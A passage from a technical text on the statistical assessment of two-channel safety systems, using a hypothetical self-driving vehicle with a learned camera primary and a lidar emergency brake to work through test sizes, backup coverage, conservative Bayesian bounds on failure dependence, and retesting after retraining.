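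Small tests can also miss dependence. In 10,000 random demands, the vehicle's channels would fail together about twice on average, compared with 0.06 times if they were independent. Even two joint failures are good evidence of dependence. But about 13% of such tests would show no joint failures, and an engineer might then wrongly report that the channels seem independent. A test report should give all four counts, along with coverage and its margin of error.

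### How many demands a test needs

If a system fails on each demand with probability *q*, it passes *N* random demands without failing with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. To have 95% confidence in a target, engineers make *N* large enough that a system which only just misses the target would pass no more than 5% of the time. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, give the standard approximation

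$$q = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}$$

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The vehicle's target of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 random demands without a joint failure. With one demand in every 100 hours, that is 30 million hours of driving. A hundred vehicles would need 34 years, driving day and night.

Testing can demonstrate less ambitious targets. The primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim, with 99% confidence, that its probability of failure per demand was no more than 1 in 1,000.

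A system that meets its target may still fail the test. One with a pfd of half the target has a 22% chance of completing 300,000 demands without a failure, and one with a tenth of the target has a 74% chance. The vehicle in its current form would typically have its first joint failure within about 5,000 demands.

The formula also depends on conditions that Bishop and Povyakalo quote from IEC 61508. The test demands must have the same mix as real ones, the tests must be independent of each other, and the engineers must notice every failure. A reactor protection system fits these conditions well. It resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state, and every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, so a failure is obvious. Road tests fit less well because their demands are often related. A thousand obstacles on one foggy morning share the same fog, so they provide much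 less evidence than a thousand unrelated demands.

To meet the coverage requirement derived from the system target, B can miss at most 1 in 300 of A's failures. By the same formula, establishing this with 95% confidence requires about 900 failures of A, all caught by B.

A fails on only 0.299% of demands, so it takes about 300,000 random demands to produce 900 failures. Testing B only on A's failures therefore saves work only if those failures are easy to collect. For example, engineers might already have a large store of recordings in which people have marked every obstacle. They could run A on all of them and check B only where A failed. The failures must still be a fair sample of those A would have in operation, and a claim about the system must allow for the uncertainty in A's pfd.

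It takes far fewer failures to show that a backup is unsuitable than to show that it is suitable. With its present coverage, B would miss about 7 of A's first 100 failures, and the chance of it missing none is about 1 in 1,000. Engineers can therefore use a small collection of failures to reject an unsuitable backup before they pay for the large test.

Recording single-channel failures as well as joint ones adds less information than one might hope. Littlewood and colleagues considered an example with 10,000 test demands and two channels known to fail on 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 demands. They used Bayesian inference, which combines test results with a prior belief, and assumed at the start that every possible degree of overlap between the channels' failures was equally likely. If the channels failed 10 times and 5 times but never together, the system's probability of failure on demand was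 95% likely to be below 1 in 5,600. An assessor who knew only that the system had not failed would get a 95% bound of 1 in 3,500.

They took the lack of joint failures in this example as a sign of negative correlation. But independent channels with these probabilities of failure on demand would fail together in only one such test in 200, so the result is just as compatible with independence. When all five of the better channel's failures coincided with the other's, the black-box calculation was too optimistic. With another common form of prior belief, the single-channel counts made no difference.

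The calculation in the example can also mislead. If neither channel fails during the test, the estimated probability of system failure rises, because the calculation assumes that the two pfds are known exactly. With the pfds fixed, more overlap between the channels' failures means that fewer demands cause any failure, which makes a test without failures more likely. Such a test therefore counts as evidence of overlap.

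### Choosing hard demands on purpose

Only about 3,000 of 300,000 random demands arise in fog, where nearly all of the vehicle's joint failures happen. Engineers can test fog deliberately and weight the result by how common fog is:

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} = \sum_i f_i \, P(\text{A and B fail} \mid \text{class } i)$$

where *f* is each class's share of demands. The target leaves room for about 9 joint failures in fog per million demands. Since fog makes up 1% of demands, the channels may fail together on at most 0.09% of foggy ones. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,300 foggy demands without a joint failure.

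The easy demands also need evidence. The two channels are allowed to fail together on at most 1 in a million of them, and confirming that by watching for joint failures would take three million easy demands, ten times as many as the random test of the whole system. Concentrating on hard demands therefore reduces testing only if engineers have another way to get evidence about the easy ones.

The test needs about 35,000 demands instead of 300,000 if B's failure rate is the same on all easy demands, because the joint failure rate on those demands is then the product of the two channels' rates. About 30,000 easy demands would produce some 30 failures of each channel, enough to estimate their rates reasonably well. Together with about 5,200 foggy demands without a joint failure, these results would support the target with 95% confidence, allowing for chance in all the counts.

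The calculation depends on the true frequency of fog. Engineers cannot get this from a test made up of chosen demands, so they have to use another source, such as logs of ordinary driving. If fog actually accounts for 2% of demands, the same results support a system pfd of only 18 in a million. Engineers should also keep some random testing, because they cannot deliberately test a hard condition that nobody has thought of.

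An overall coverage figure should weight each class of demand by its share of A's failures. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, warn against weighting by its share of demands. Suppose B catches 99.9% of A's failures on easy demands, which are 99% of the total, and 90% in fog, which accounts for the other 1%. Weighting by demands gives 99.8% coverage, which would comfortably meet the requirement. But 67% of A's failures happen in fog, so the true coverage is 93.3%. In other systems, the same mistake could make coverage look too low.

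### Where simulation and fault injection mislead

Simulation can easily produce rare demands, but it includes only the difficulties that somebody has modelled. Suppose a simulator's fog blurs the camera images but leaves the laser returns unchanged. B would then fail as rarely in fog as elsewhere, and the vehicle's system pfd would appear to be 3 in a million instead of 201. A simulator can model each sensor roughly correctly on average and still badly misrepresent the dependence between them. Before relying on simulated joint failures, engineers should check that fog, rain and glare affect both sensors in the simulator as they do in reality.

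In fault injection, engineers cause failures on purpose and count how many the backup catches. The simplest version for the vehicle would be to delete A's detections on randomly chosen demands. B would catch 99.8% of these artificial failures, because they occur mainly on easy demands. This breaks the link between A's failures and hard conditions, which the engineers were trying to measure. Bansal and colleagues' simulated tests of Synergistic Simplex had a similar limitation, since replaying commands from an empty road made the learned system miss the obstacle however easy it was to see.

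Popov and Strigini argue that, for any component that checks another, changing the mix of faults or demands could in principle change coverage to anything between 0 and 100%. They think extrapolation is reasonable in some cases, such as computer faults caused by cosmic rays. Engineers can expose the computer to stronger radiation of the same kind, which makes faults more frequent without changing their type. Even then, the faults must not arrive so quickly that a new one occurs before the system has handled the last.

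Injected design faults may have little in common with real ones. Popov and Strigini see no reason why even ranking products by their performance under injected faults should match their ranking in use. They still consider fault injection useful for finding bugs in a backup. For a learned primary, the best test cases are failures that the network produced on realistic demands.

### Worst cases from partial knowledge

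When engineers cannot run enough paired tests, they can still calculate a worst case from what they know about the channels. These conservative bounds never assume that failures are independent overall, but they differ in the data they need.

Failure rates for each class of demand give the simplest improvement on the better-channel rule. Within a class, the two channels cannot fail together more often than the one that does better there, so

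$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \leq \sum_i f_i \min(a_i, b_i)$$

where *a* and *b* are the channels' failure rates in the class. This does not help with the vehicle in fog, because B is at least as good as A in both classes and the bound is still B's pfd of about 2 in 1,000. If B's hard demands involve matt black objects instead, the bound falls to 1 in 1,000, since A covers B's weak class and B covers A's. *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems* (2003) found that bounds based on data about individual channels can sometimes come very close to the true system pfd. How close they come depends heavily on how much the failure rates vary between kinds of demand and how much of that detail the data record.

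Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, need only the difficulty of the hardest and easiest demands. Their method applies to channels with the same difficulty function, such as two networks trained in the same way. For a given average difficulty, joint failures are most common when every demand is either as hard or as easy as possible. If *h* and *l* are the highest and lowest difficulties and *p* is the expected pfd of each channel, then

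$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \leq (h + l)\,p - h\,l$$

If the engineers know only the ratio *k* = *h*/*l*, the bound is

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \leq \frac{(k+1)^2}{4k}\,p^2$$

as long as *p* is no more than 2/(*k* + 1). With two copies of the vehicle's camera network, *h* is 20% and *l* is 0.1%. Knowing both gives a bound of 401 in a million, which is also the true value because the example has only two levels of difficulty. Knowing only the ratio gives 451 in a million. Knowing only *h*, and taking *l* as zero, gives 598.

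A high minimum difficulty makes the bound tighter. Bishop and Strigini illustrate this with about 3,000 programs written for one simple problem, where 23% of the programs failed on the hardest input and 10% on the easiest. With so little variation, a pair would on average fail together at most 17% more often than independence predicts. Trained networks that almost never fail on easy demands have a much larger ratio of maximum to minimum difficulty, so this method helps less with them.

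The main obstacle is estimating the difficulty of each demand. Bishop and Strigini wrote that nobody had a credible way to do this for a particular safety system. They tried estimating it from the amount of logic that each demand uses, but called this preliminary. Developers can estimate difficulty for neural networks by training many of them, but the hardest demand in operation may not be in the test set. Like Eckhardt and Lee's results, the bound is an average over possible pairs, and it leaves out shared faults such as a wrong specification.

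Bishop and Povyakalo address a more practical difficulty, which is that the two channels may not be available for testing at the same time. At both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, engineers could test only one part of the computerised protection system. For a one-out-of-two system, the method adds together the failure-free tests of the two channels:

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \leq \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N_A + N_B}$$

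150,000 tests of A and 150,000 separate tests of B count for as much as 300,000 tests of the whole system, because any demand that defeats the system must defeat both channels, so a test of either one could reveal it. This doesn't require assuming that the channels fail independently.

But the method requires both channels to pass every test. The vehicle's camera network fails on about 1 demand in 334, so it would fail about 450 times in 150,000 tests. The method suits conventional software that engineers expect to pass every test, but they can't use it to claim credit for a typical learned primary.

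### A driving simulation in which training reduced coverage

Even a good measurement of coverage applies only to the primary that the engineers tested. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied what happens to an unchanged backup as the primary learns. They had found no earlier study of the question.

Their primary was a single neural network that learned by trial and error to drive a car in the CARLA simulator. The backup was a safety monitor with no learned parts. It used lidar to find objects ahead, estimated their relative speed from two successive scans, and triggered emergency braking when the car got too close. This arrangement is much like the hypothetical vehicle's, except that the network controlled all the driving.

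The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 trips with four traffic levels and four random variations of each. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The simulator then replayed the same drive with the monitor running. If the original drive had ended in a crash, the monitor could brake only in the two seconds before the crash. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

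The replay was necessary because a monitor free to brake at any time could change the drive. An early, needless stop might keep the car from ever meeting the hazard, so the researchers would not learn whether the monitor could have dealt with it.

Without the monitor, the stage 5 network was clearly the safest of the five. In default traffic, it had 0.29 crashes per kilometre, compared with 0.50 at stage 2, the next best. But the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%. The same happened at every level of traffic:

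| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Change with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

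With twice as many vehicles, the better network crashed 26% less often than the earlier one on its own, but 18% more often with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the earlier network happened to make mistakes that the monitor handled well. Further training removed many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so it could not prevent a larger share of those that remained.

That explains the fall in coverage but not the rise in crashes. If training had only removed mistakes, the monitored car could not have become less safe. The stage 5 network must also have crashed in situations that the stage 2 network handled or never got into, and the monitor must have failed to prevent enough of these new crashes to outweigh the improvement.

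If coverage had stayed at the level measured at stage 2, the car would have had 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, averaged over the four traffic levels. The measured rate was 0.174, so assuming constant coverage would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

The effect varied during training. From stage 1 to stage 2, crashes without the monitor fell by nearly half in default traffic while coverage stayed at 76%. At every traffic level, the monitored car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. Rounding in the published figures could account for the 4% increase in default traffic, but not the 18% increase. The paper gives no margins of error, and all five networks came from a single course of training.

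Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate for real cars. Their car still crashed every few kilometres at the end of training, and nobody knows whether a mature system would behave the same way. They also counted all crashes equally, whether the car touched a fence slowly or hit pedestrians at speed.

In their set-up, the monitor also could not cause crashes. On a real road, sudden needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. With twice as many vehicles, the monitor's false alarm rate doubled from 0.4% in stage 1 to 0.8% in stage 5. The simulator ran at ten steps per second, so if the rate applies to each step, 0.8% is about one false alarm every 12 seconds, and a car that acted on all of them would be very hard to use.

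There seems to be no published replication with better-trained networks or repeated training runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) studies a different kind of monitor, which gathers evidence over time that a robot is leaving its safe range of states. It notes that the monitor depends on both the robot's control policy and the function that defines the safe range. In some tests, the robot arm left that range within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to stop it. This suggests that a training update could lower the monitor's coverage by removing mostly slow failures, because the monitor would then catch a smaller share of those that remained.

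### What to retest after each update

According to Popov and Strigini, the only kind of update that is certain not to make the system worse is one that corrects the primary on some demands and causes no failures on demands it used to handle. Retraining a network does not guarantee this, because it can change the network's answer on any input.

Suppose an update halves channel A's failure rate on easy demands, from 0.1% to 0.05%, but raises it in fog from 20% to 22%. A's pfd falls by 10%, from 0.299% to 0.270%, but the system pfd rises by 10%, from 201 to 220 in a million. The update would pass a release test based only on A's average pfd.

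An efficient early check is to run the old and new versions of A on the same recorded demands. Only demands where one version succeeds and the other fails can affect the system pfd, which changes by

$$P(\text{only new A fails, and B fails}) - P(\text{only old A fails, and B fails})$$

Engineers therefore need to run B only on those demands. If B misses many of the new failures, they can reject the update without a full test. Passing this check is weaker evidence, because the recordings may contain too few joint failures to reveal a small but important increase.

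Old recordings also lack some of the demands that arise when the update changes how the vehicle drives. For example, a network that approaches junctions faster creates demands with less time to brake. Popov and Strigini point out that the cases a checker must handle depend on the primary, even when the outside world stays the same. Testing such an update requires new drives or a simulation in which the new network controls the vehicle.

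How much formal testing an update requires depends on the evidence behind the original claim:

| Basis of the claim | What to repeat after retraining A, if nothing else has changed |
|---|---|
| Random tests of the whole system | The full test, about 300,000 demands without a joint failure |
| Coverage | A's pfd, and B's performance on about 900 failures of the new A |
| Both channels' failure rates in each class | A's failure rate in every class |
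| Bin-filling | A's overall pfd |

The old collection of A's failures cannot support a new coverage claim, because the updated network may succeed on many of those demands and fail on different ones. The collection is still useful for checking that old mistakes have not returned.

The bin-filling bound of Bishop and colleagues is the easiest to keep up to date, because it already covers the worst distribution of A's failures. But if an update changes how the vehicle drives, engineers must recheck that B's failure rate is constant within each class and that the mix of demands is the same. They must also retest after changing B's settings, moving a sensor or bringing the vehicle to a new city, even if A is unchanged.

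Separate tests of the two channels cannot replace paired tests, except to obtain pessimistic bounds like this one. Popov and Strigini note that a checker's coverage is meaningless until someone specifies the primary, or the range of primaries, it will work with. A supplier who advertises a lidar brake with "99.7% coverage" must therefore say which network's failures it caught. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the network and monitor together every time the network changes, and acknowledge that this is far more work than testing each separately. If a vehicle needs 30 million hours of driving to confirm its target, monthly updates would make a full road test of each version impossible.

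## Making a claim when independence is in doubt

Engineers seeking a licence for a real two-channel protection system had to show that its pfd was no more than 1 in a million. They claimed 1 in 10,000 for one channel and 1 in 100 for the other, and multiplied the two. They knew the channels might not fail independently, but they considered the product cautious because they believed that both channels were much better than claimed and that the designs differed enough to keep any dependence modest. Littlewood and Povyakalo heard this argument from the engineers and tried to work out when it is justified.

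Overstating each channel's failure rate can sometimes compensate for dependence between the channels. If each channel failed a tenth as often as claimed, independent channels would fail together once in 100 million demands. A claim of one joint failure in a million demands would then be true as long as dependence made joint failures no more than 100 times as common. The hypothetical vehicle's channels fail together 34 times as often as independent ones would, so claiming six times the true failure rate for each channel would be cautious enough.

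The engineers, however, did not quantify either their caution about each channel or the dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that the argument uses pessimism about each channel to offset optimism about how the two fail together. These are very different things, and without numbers nobody can tell whether the pessimism is enough.

### Putting a number on the doubt

Littlewood and Povyakalo call two channels "not worse than independent" if the system pfd is no higher than the product of the channel pfds. They ask the assessor to state one judgement, the doubt *d*, which is the probability that this condition is false.

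The condition is easier to defend than independence itself because it covers a range of possibilities. Exact independence is only one of many possible degrees of overlap, and nobody has grounds for being 90% confident in it. Yet safety engineers told Littlewood and Povyakalo that they could be, for example, 90% confident that two channels would fail independently.

The bound follows in two steps. With probability 1 − *d*, the system pfd is at most the product. With probability *d* it is higher, but it still cannot exceed the pfd of the better channel. The assessor's overall probability that the system fails on the next demand is therefore

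$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \leq (1-d)\,\text{pfd}_A\,\text{pfd}_B + d\,\min(\text{pfd}_A, \text{pfd}_B)$$

For the vehicle, the product is 5.95 in a million and the better channel's pfd is 1,990 in a million. An assessor with 1% doubt gets

$$0.99 \times 5.95 + 0.01 \times 1{,}990 \approx 25.8 \text{ in a million}$$

or 2.6 in 100,000, which misses the target of 1 in 100,000. About three-quarters of this comes from the doubt. To meet the target, the doubt can be at most

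$$d = \frac{10 - 5.95}{1{,}990 - 5.95} \approx 0.2\%$$

The assessor would have to be 99.8% sure that the channels are not worse than independent.

The engineers with the protection system could not allow for any doubt about independence, because the product of their channel claims already equalled the target. A 1% doubt would double their figure to 2 in a million, and a 10% doubt would raise it to 11 in a million. To use this method, they would first have to justify lower figures for the channels.

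### How clean tests reduce the bound

Testing the whole system can reduce the doubt. The system succeeds on a demand if at least one channel works, and a long run of demands without a system failure makes a high system pfd less plausible. Bayesian inference quantifies this by weighting each possible system pfd, *p*, by (1 − *p*)^*N*, the probability that a system with that pfd would get through *N* demands without failing.

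The calculation normally needs a complete prior belief, with a probability for every possible system pfd. The assessor has supplied only *d*, and infinitely many prior beliefs fit it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the worst result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method and applied it to single channels.

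The worst prior belief puts all its probability on two values of the system pfd. The assessor places probability 1 − *d* on values between zero and the product, and probability *d* on values between the product and the better channel's pfd. Before any tests, moving any of this probability to a higher pfd raises the average. The average is therefore highest, and equals the bound above, when all of the 1 − *d* is at the product and all of the *d* is at the better channel's pfd.

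Clean tests leave the lower point where it is. Moving it down would reduce its own pfd and also make it fit the clean tests better, which would take weight away from the upper point. The upper point does move, because a very bad system would probably have failed during the tests. The worst position for it is a system bad enough to matter but good enough to have survived. Littlewood and Povyakalo give an example with two channels that each have a pfd of 1 in 1,000, an initial doubt of 10% and 2,000 clean demands. Trying three positions for the upper point shows the effect:

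| System pfd if worse than independent | Chance of 2,000 clean demands | Doubt after the tests | Overall probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in a million | 14% | 1.5% | 15.8 in a million |
| 540 in a million | 34% | 3.6% | 20.6 in a million |
| 200 in a million | 67% | 6.9% | 14.8 in a million |

The middle row is the worst case. The tests have reduced the bound from about 1 in 10,000 to 2.1 in 100,000. In general, if *y* is the product of the channel pfds and *z* is the upper point, the bound is

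$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \leq \max_z \frac{(1-d)\,y\,(1-y)^N + d\,z\,(1-z)^N}{(1-d)(1-y)^N + d\,(1-z)^N}$$

where *z* can be anything from *y* to the better channel's pfd. More clean tests bring the bound closer to *y* but never below it.

The number of tests needed depends heavily on the initial doubt. These figures are for a claim of 1 in a million, using two pairs of channels whose pfds both multiply to 1 in 10 million. The one for 5% doubt in the first row comes from applying the formula, and the others are Littlewood and Povyakalo's:

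| Channel pfds | 10% doubt | 5% doubt | 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 43,667 clean demands | about 21,000 | 1,055 |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 | 10,642 | none | none |

The second pair needs fewer tests because its better channel alone comes within a factor of ten of the target. Littlewood and Povyakalo point out that needing such a reliable channel goes against the purpose of using two, which is to build a very reliable system from moderately reliable parts. The larger number of tests in the first row may still be feasible, since engineers planned about 50,000 test cases for a later British reactor design.

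If both channels fail together even once during the tests, the bound returns to the better channel's pfd and stays there however many clean demands follow. This happens because the assessor has said only that the system pfd is probably below the product, which allows it to be zero. In the worst case, all of the probability below the product is at zero, and one failure rules zero out, leaving only the assessor's doubt that the pfd is below the product. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes this effect for single systems. To avoid it, the assessor also needs evidence to support a belief that the system is very reliable but not almost perfect.

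### The largest doubt a claim can tolerate

Littlewood and Povyakalo think the method is most useful in reverse. A regulator takes the channel pfds, the target and the number of clean demands from the developer's safety argument and calculates how much doubt the claim can tolerate. If *T* is the target, the largest tolerable doubt is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{z-T}{T-y}\left(\dfrac{1-z}{1-y}\right)^N}$$

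where *z* is now the better channel's pfd or (1 + *NT*)/(*N* + 1), whichever is smaller. A regulator whose own doubt is higher than this rejects the claim. The developer can no longer rely on an unstated belief about dependence, because the regulator can say exactly how strong that belief has to be.

For example, if two channels each fail on 1 in 10,000 demands and the target for the pair is 1 in a million, 10,000 demands without a failure allow a doubt of up to 2.6%, and 100,000 allow up to 23%. Littlewood and Povyakalo tentatively consider the second case realistic for channels built to safety-critical standards.

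The same formula gives the results below for the vehicle. The last column shows how likely the vehicle is to complete the tests without a joint failure, given its true system pfd of 201 in a million.

| Clean demands | Largest tolerable doubt | Chance that the vehicle passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | no test |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 13% |
| 30,000 | 27% | 0.2% |

An assessor with 1% doubt about independence would accept the vehicle after 1,000 clean demands, even though its system pfd is 20 times the target. A vehicle with that pfd would pass this test about four times out of five. The calculation is correct, but the assessor's doubt was too low. A doubt of 1% would be reasonable if at most one in a hundred pairs with similar evidence were worse than independent. An assessor who knows that fog affects both cameras and lidar has no reason to believe that about this pair.

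When engineers know of a shared difficulty like this, they should take it out of the doubt and calculate it directly. They can divide the demands into classes and apply the doubt bound within each one:

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \leq \sum_i f_i\left[(1-d)\,a_i b_i + d\,\min(a_i, b_i)\right]$$

As before, *f* is the class's share of demands, and *a* and *b* are the channels' failure rates in that class. With 1% doubt in each class, the vehicle's bound is 219 in a million, slightly above the true figure. The doubt now covers only the dependence that remains within fog and within easy conditions, so a small value is much easier to defend.

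### Where a figure for doubt could come from

Littlewood and Povyakalo see putting a number on the doubt as a major difficulty with their method. Engineers are willing to give a number and usually support it with detailed knowledge of how the channels were designed and built. It is much less clear how that knowledge justifies 5% rather than 1%, and this choice can change the number of tests by a factor of 20.

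Hardly any data exist to check such judgements. Littlewood and Povyakalo found one data point, in the Knight–Leveson experiment. For 139 of 162 pairs of programs, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the pair was no worse than independent. They use the remaining 14% to estimate the doubt for a randomly chosen pair. That estimate may well be too low, because a test can miss dependence between programs that rarely fail, and six of the 27 never failed. The programs were also much simpler than a real protection system. With 14% doubt and no tests, the vehicle's bound would be about 290 in a million.

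Operators of real two-channel systems could provide better data by recording every occasion on which one channel failed and the other did not. Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no operator that did this routinely. They also suggest learning from earlier systems of the same kind that have proved safe in use. An assessor could calculate the largest doubt that each earlier claim could have tolerated and use the smallest of these figures for the new system. The new approval would then be at least as strict as the earlier ones, although this wouldn't show that the figure is correct.

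The available measurements give little support for assuming only a small doubt about the independence of two learned channels. Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 between image classifiers. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports values from 0.58 to 0.92 for components of systems built from AI agents. An assessor who expects any positive correlation should set the doubt close to 100%, which brings the bound close to the pfd of the better channel.

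### Doubt about the channels and the tests

The bound treats the two channel pfds as known, but in practice engineers estimate them. During the licensing of Sizewell B, experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original requirement of 1 in 10,000 for the software-based channel. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, partly because the simpler backup could support a stronger claim. According to Bishop and colleagues, part of the reasoning seems to have been that reasonable confidence in 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

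They show that such a step needs far more than reasonable confidence. Suppose an expert has a doubt *x* that a channel's pfd is below *y*. If the expert can say nothing else, the channel might fail on every demand when the claim is wrong. The probability of failure is then bounded only by

$$x + y - xy$$

To treat 1 in 1,000 as true on this basis, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure of 1 in 10,000.

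A small number of tests without failure also helps here. An expert who is 99% sure that a channel's pfd is below 1 in 2,000 can initially claim only about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without failure, the claim improves to about 1 in 1,750. Further testing cannot improve it beyond 1 in 2,000 unless the expert also thinks the channel may have no faults.

Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest calculating a cautious figure like this for each channel and using both in the doubt bound. But uncertainty about the channels can be dependent, just as their failures can, and this method can go wrong if one mistake would affect both figures. Suppose each channel's pfd is 1 in 1,000 if fog is as rare as the engineers think and 3 in 1,000 if it is more common, and the two cases are equally likely. Each channel's average pfd is 2 in 1,000, and the product of the averages is 4 in a million. The average of the products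 is higher, at 5 in a million, because both pfds are high in the same case.

The bound is also conservative only for the quantity that the assessor calculated, which is the average of the assessor's beliefs about the system pfd. It is not a 95% confidence limit, which may have a different worst-case prior belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving vehicles, shows that reusing the worst prior belief for one measure to calculate another can give an optimistic answer. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with driving logs. If a log records that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, cautious assumptions about the missing detail can still lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

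More cautious assumptions can require much more testing. In one of Salako and Muhammad's 2025 examples, an assessor wants 99% confidence that a system will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts from the belief that every probability of failure on demand (pfd) is equally likely, the system must first handle 4,602 demands without failure. If the assessor commits to only three probabilities taken from that same belief, the worst case requires 46,861.

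The calculations also assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include the assessor's doubt about that assumption in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that a very long run of clean tests can eventually reduce confidence in a system, because the run could come from a very good system or from a worse one whose later tests all resembled the first test.

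### Claims about a system that changes

All of this reasoning assumes that the system and its demand profile stay fixed. Retraining the vehicle's camera network changes the system, and sending the vehicle to a foggier city changes the demand profile. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumptions when they apply conservative Bayesian inference to neural networks, and list relaxing them as an open challenge.

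Some recent papers propose ways to reuse the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle whose record comes from autumn and winter and which will now operate in spring and summer. The old record does not automatically apply, but an assessor may have good reasons to think that the new conditions are no more dangerous. The method combines the assessor's stated confidence in that judgement with the old and new evidence, so the vehicle needs fewer new tests. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* works out what tests under one mix of demands can support about another.

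For a retrained primary, the corresponding belief would be that the new pair is no worse than the old one. A small doubt about this matters as much as a small doubt about independence. If there is a 1% chance that the update made the pair worse, and only the backup's pfd limits how much worse, that alone can add 20 in a million to the vehicle's bound, twice the target. Better test results for the primary cannot support this belief either. In the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, further training made the network safer by itself but made the car crash more often with its monitor running.

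### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

The doubt so far has been about particular steps in the argument. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applies the same reasoning to the argument as a whole. Careful analyses by competent people sometimes turn out to be wrong, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. Strigini imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models meet their claim of at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have an accident once in 100 flights. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model should then believe in a risk of up to

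$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

per flight. This is 10,000 times the certified figure, and almost all of it comes from the models whose certification was wrong.

*Probing the Improbable* had divided risk in the same way in 2008. It argued that a safety report on the Large Hadron Collider could not settle whether the accelerator was safe while the chance of an error in the report's argument was much larger than the risk the report calculated.

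The doubt bound for two channels has the same form, with the product of the pfds in place of the certified figure and the better channel's pfd as the worst case if the claim about dependence is wrong. In both cases, making the main claim more ambitious hardly lowers the bound. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example with 99% confidence in a claim of one accident in a billion demands and a worst case of 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The resulting bound is about 1 in 100,000. It would still be about 1 in 100,000 if one in a trillion were proved with the same confidence.

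Accident-free operation reduces the bound slowly. An assessor who is 80% confident in a pfd of 1 in 100,000, but doesn't know how bad the system might otherwise be, needs about 1,000 accident-free demands to support a claim of even 1 in 10,000. This supports the common practice of first putting a few units into service and watching them closely. Bishop and colleagues also want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, so that assessors have some basis for their doubt.

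Designers can reduce the early risk with what Strigini calls a backup claim, a weaker claim that should hold even if the main claim is false. Suppose the vehicle's engineers are 99% confident that it meets its target of 10 missed obstacles in a million. If they are wrong, it might miss as many as 1 in 100, so the bound is 110 in a million. If they can show that the lidar brake alone would still miss no more than 1 in 500, the bound falls to 30 in a million.

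This advantage disappears after about 500 clean demands, or 50,000 hours of driving. By then the record alone makes anything worse than 1 in 500 implausible, so the bound is about 17 in a million with or without the backup claim. The backup claim also needs its own evidence. If the main claim is wrong because the engineers underestimated how common fog is, a figure for the lidar based on the same estimate will be wrong too.

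## When the backup is simple enough to be free of faults

The methods so far assume that the backup fails on some demands, so engineers must measure or bound how often the primary also fails on those demands. But a very simple backup might contain no dangerous fault, in which case it would never fail and dependence would not matter. Nobody can be certain that a channel has no faults, but an assessor may be able to estimate the probability that it has none. This probability is easier to combine with the primary's pfd than the backup's pfd is.

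### The two protection systems at Sizewell B

The idea came from the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where the primary protection system runs on software and the secondary is hard-wired. The primary has about 100,000 lines of code because it does far more than shut the reactor down, including testing its own hardware. The secondary does much less and needs no software.

According to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), the nuclear inspectorate would not let the software operate until the plant's owner had made an acceptable safety case. Littlewood and Rushby explain that nobody thought it plausible to claim so much code was free of faults, so the primary channel only had to have a probability of failure on demand of no more than 1 in 1,000.

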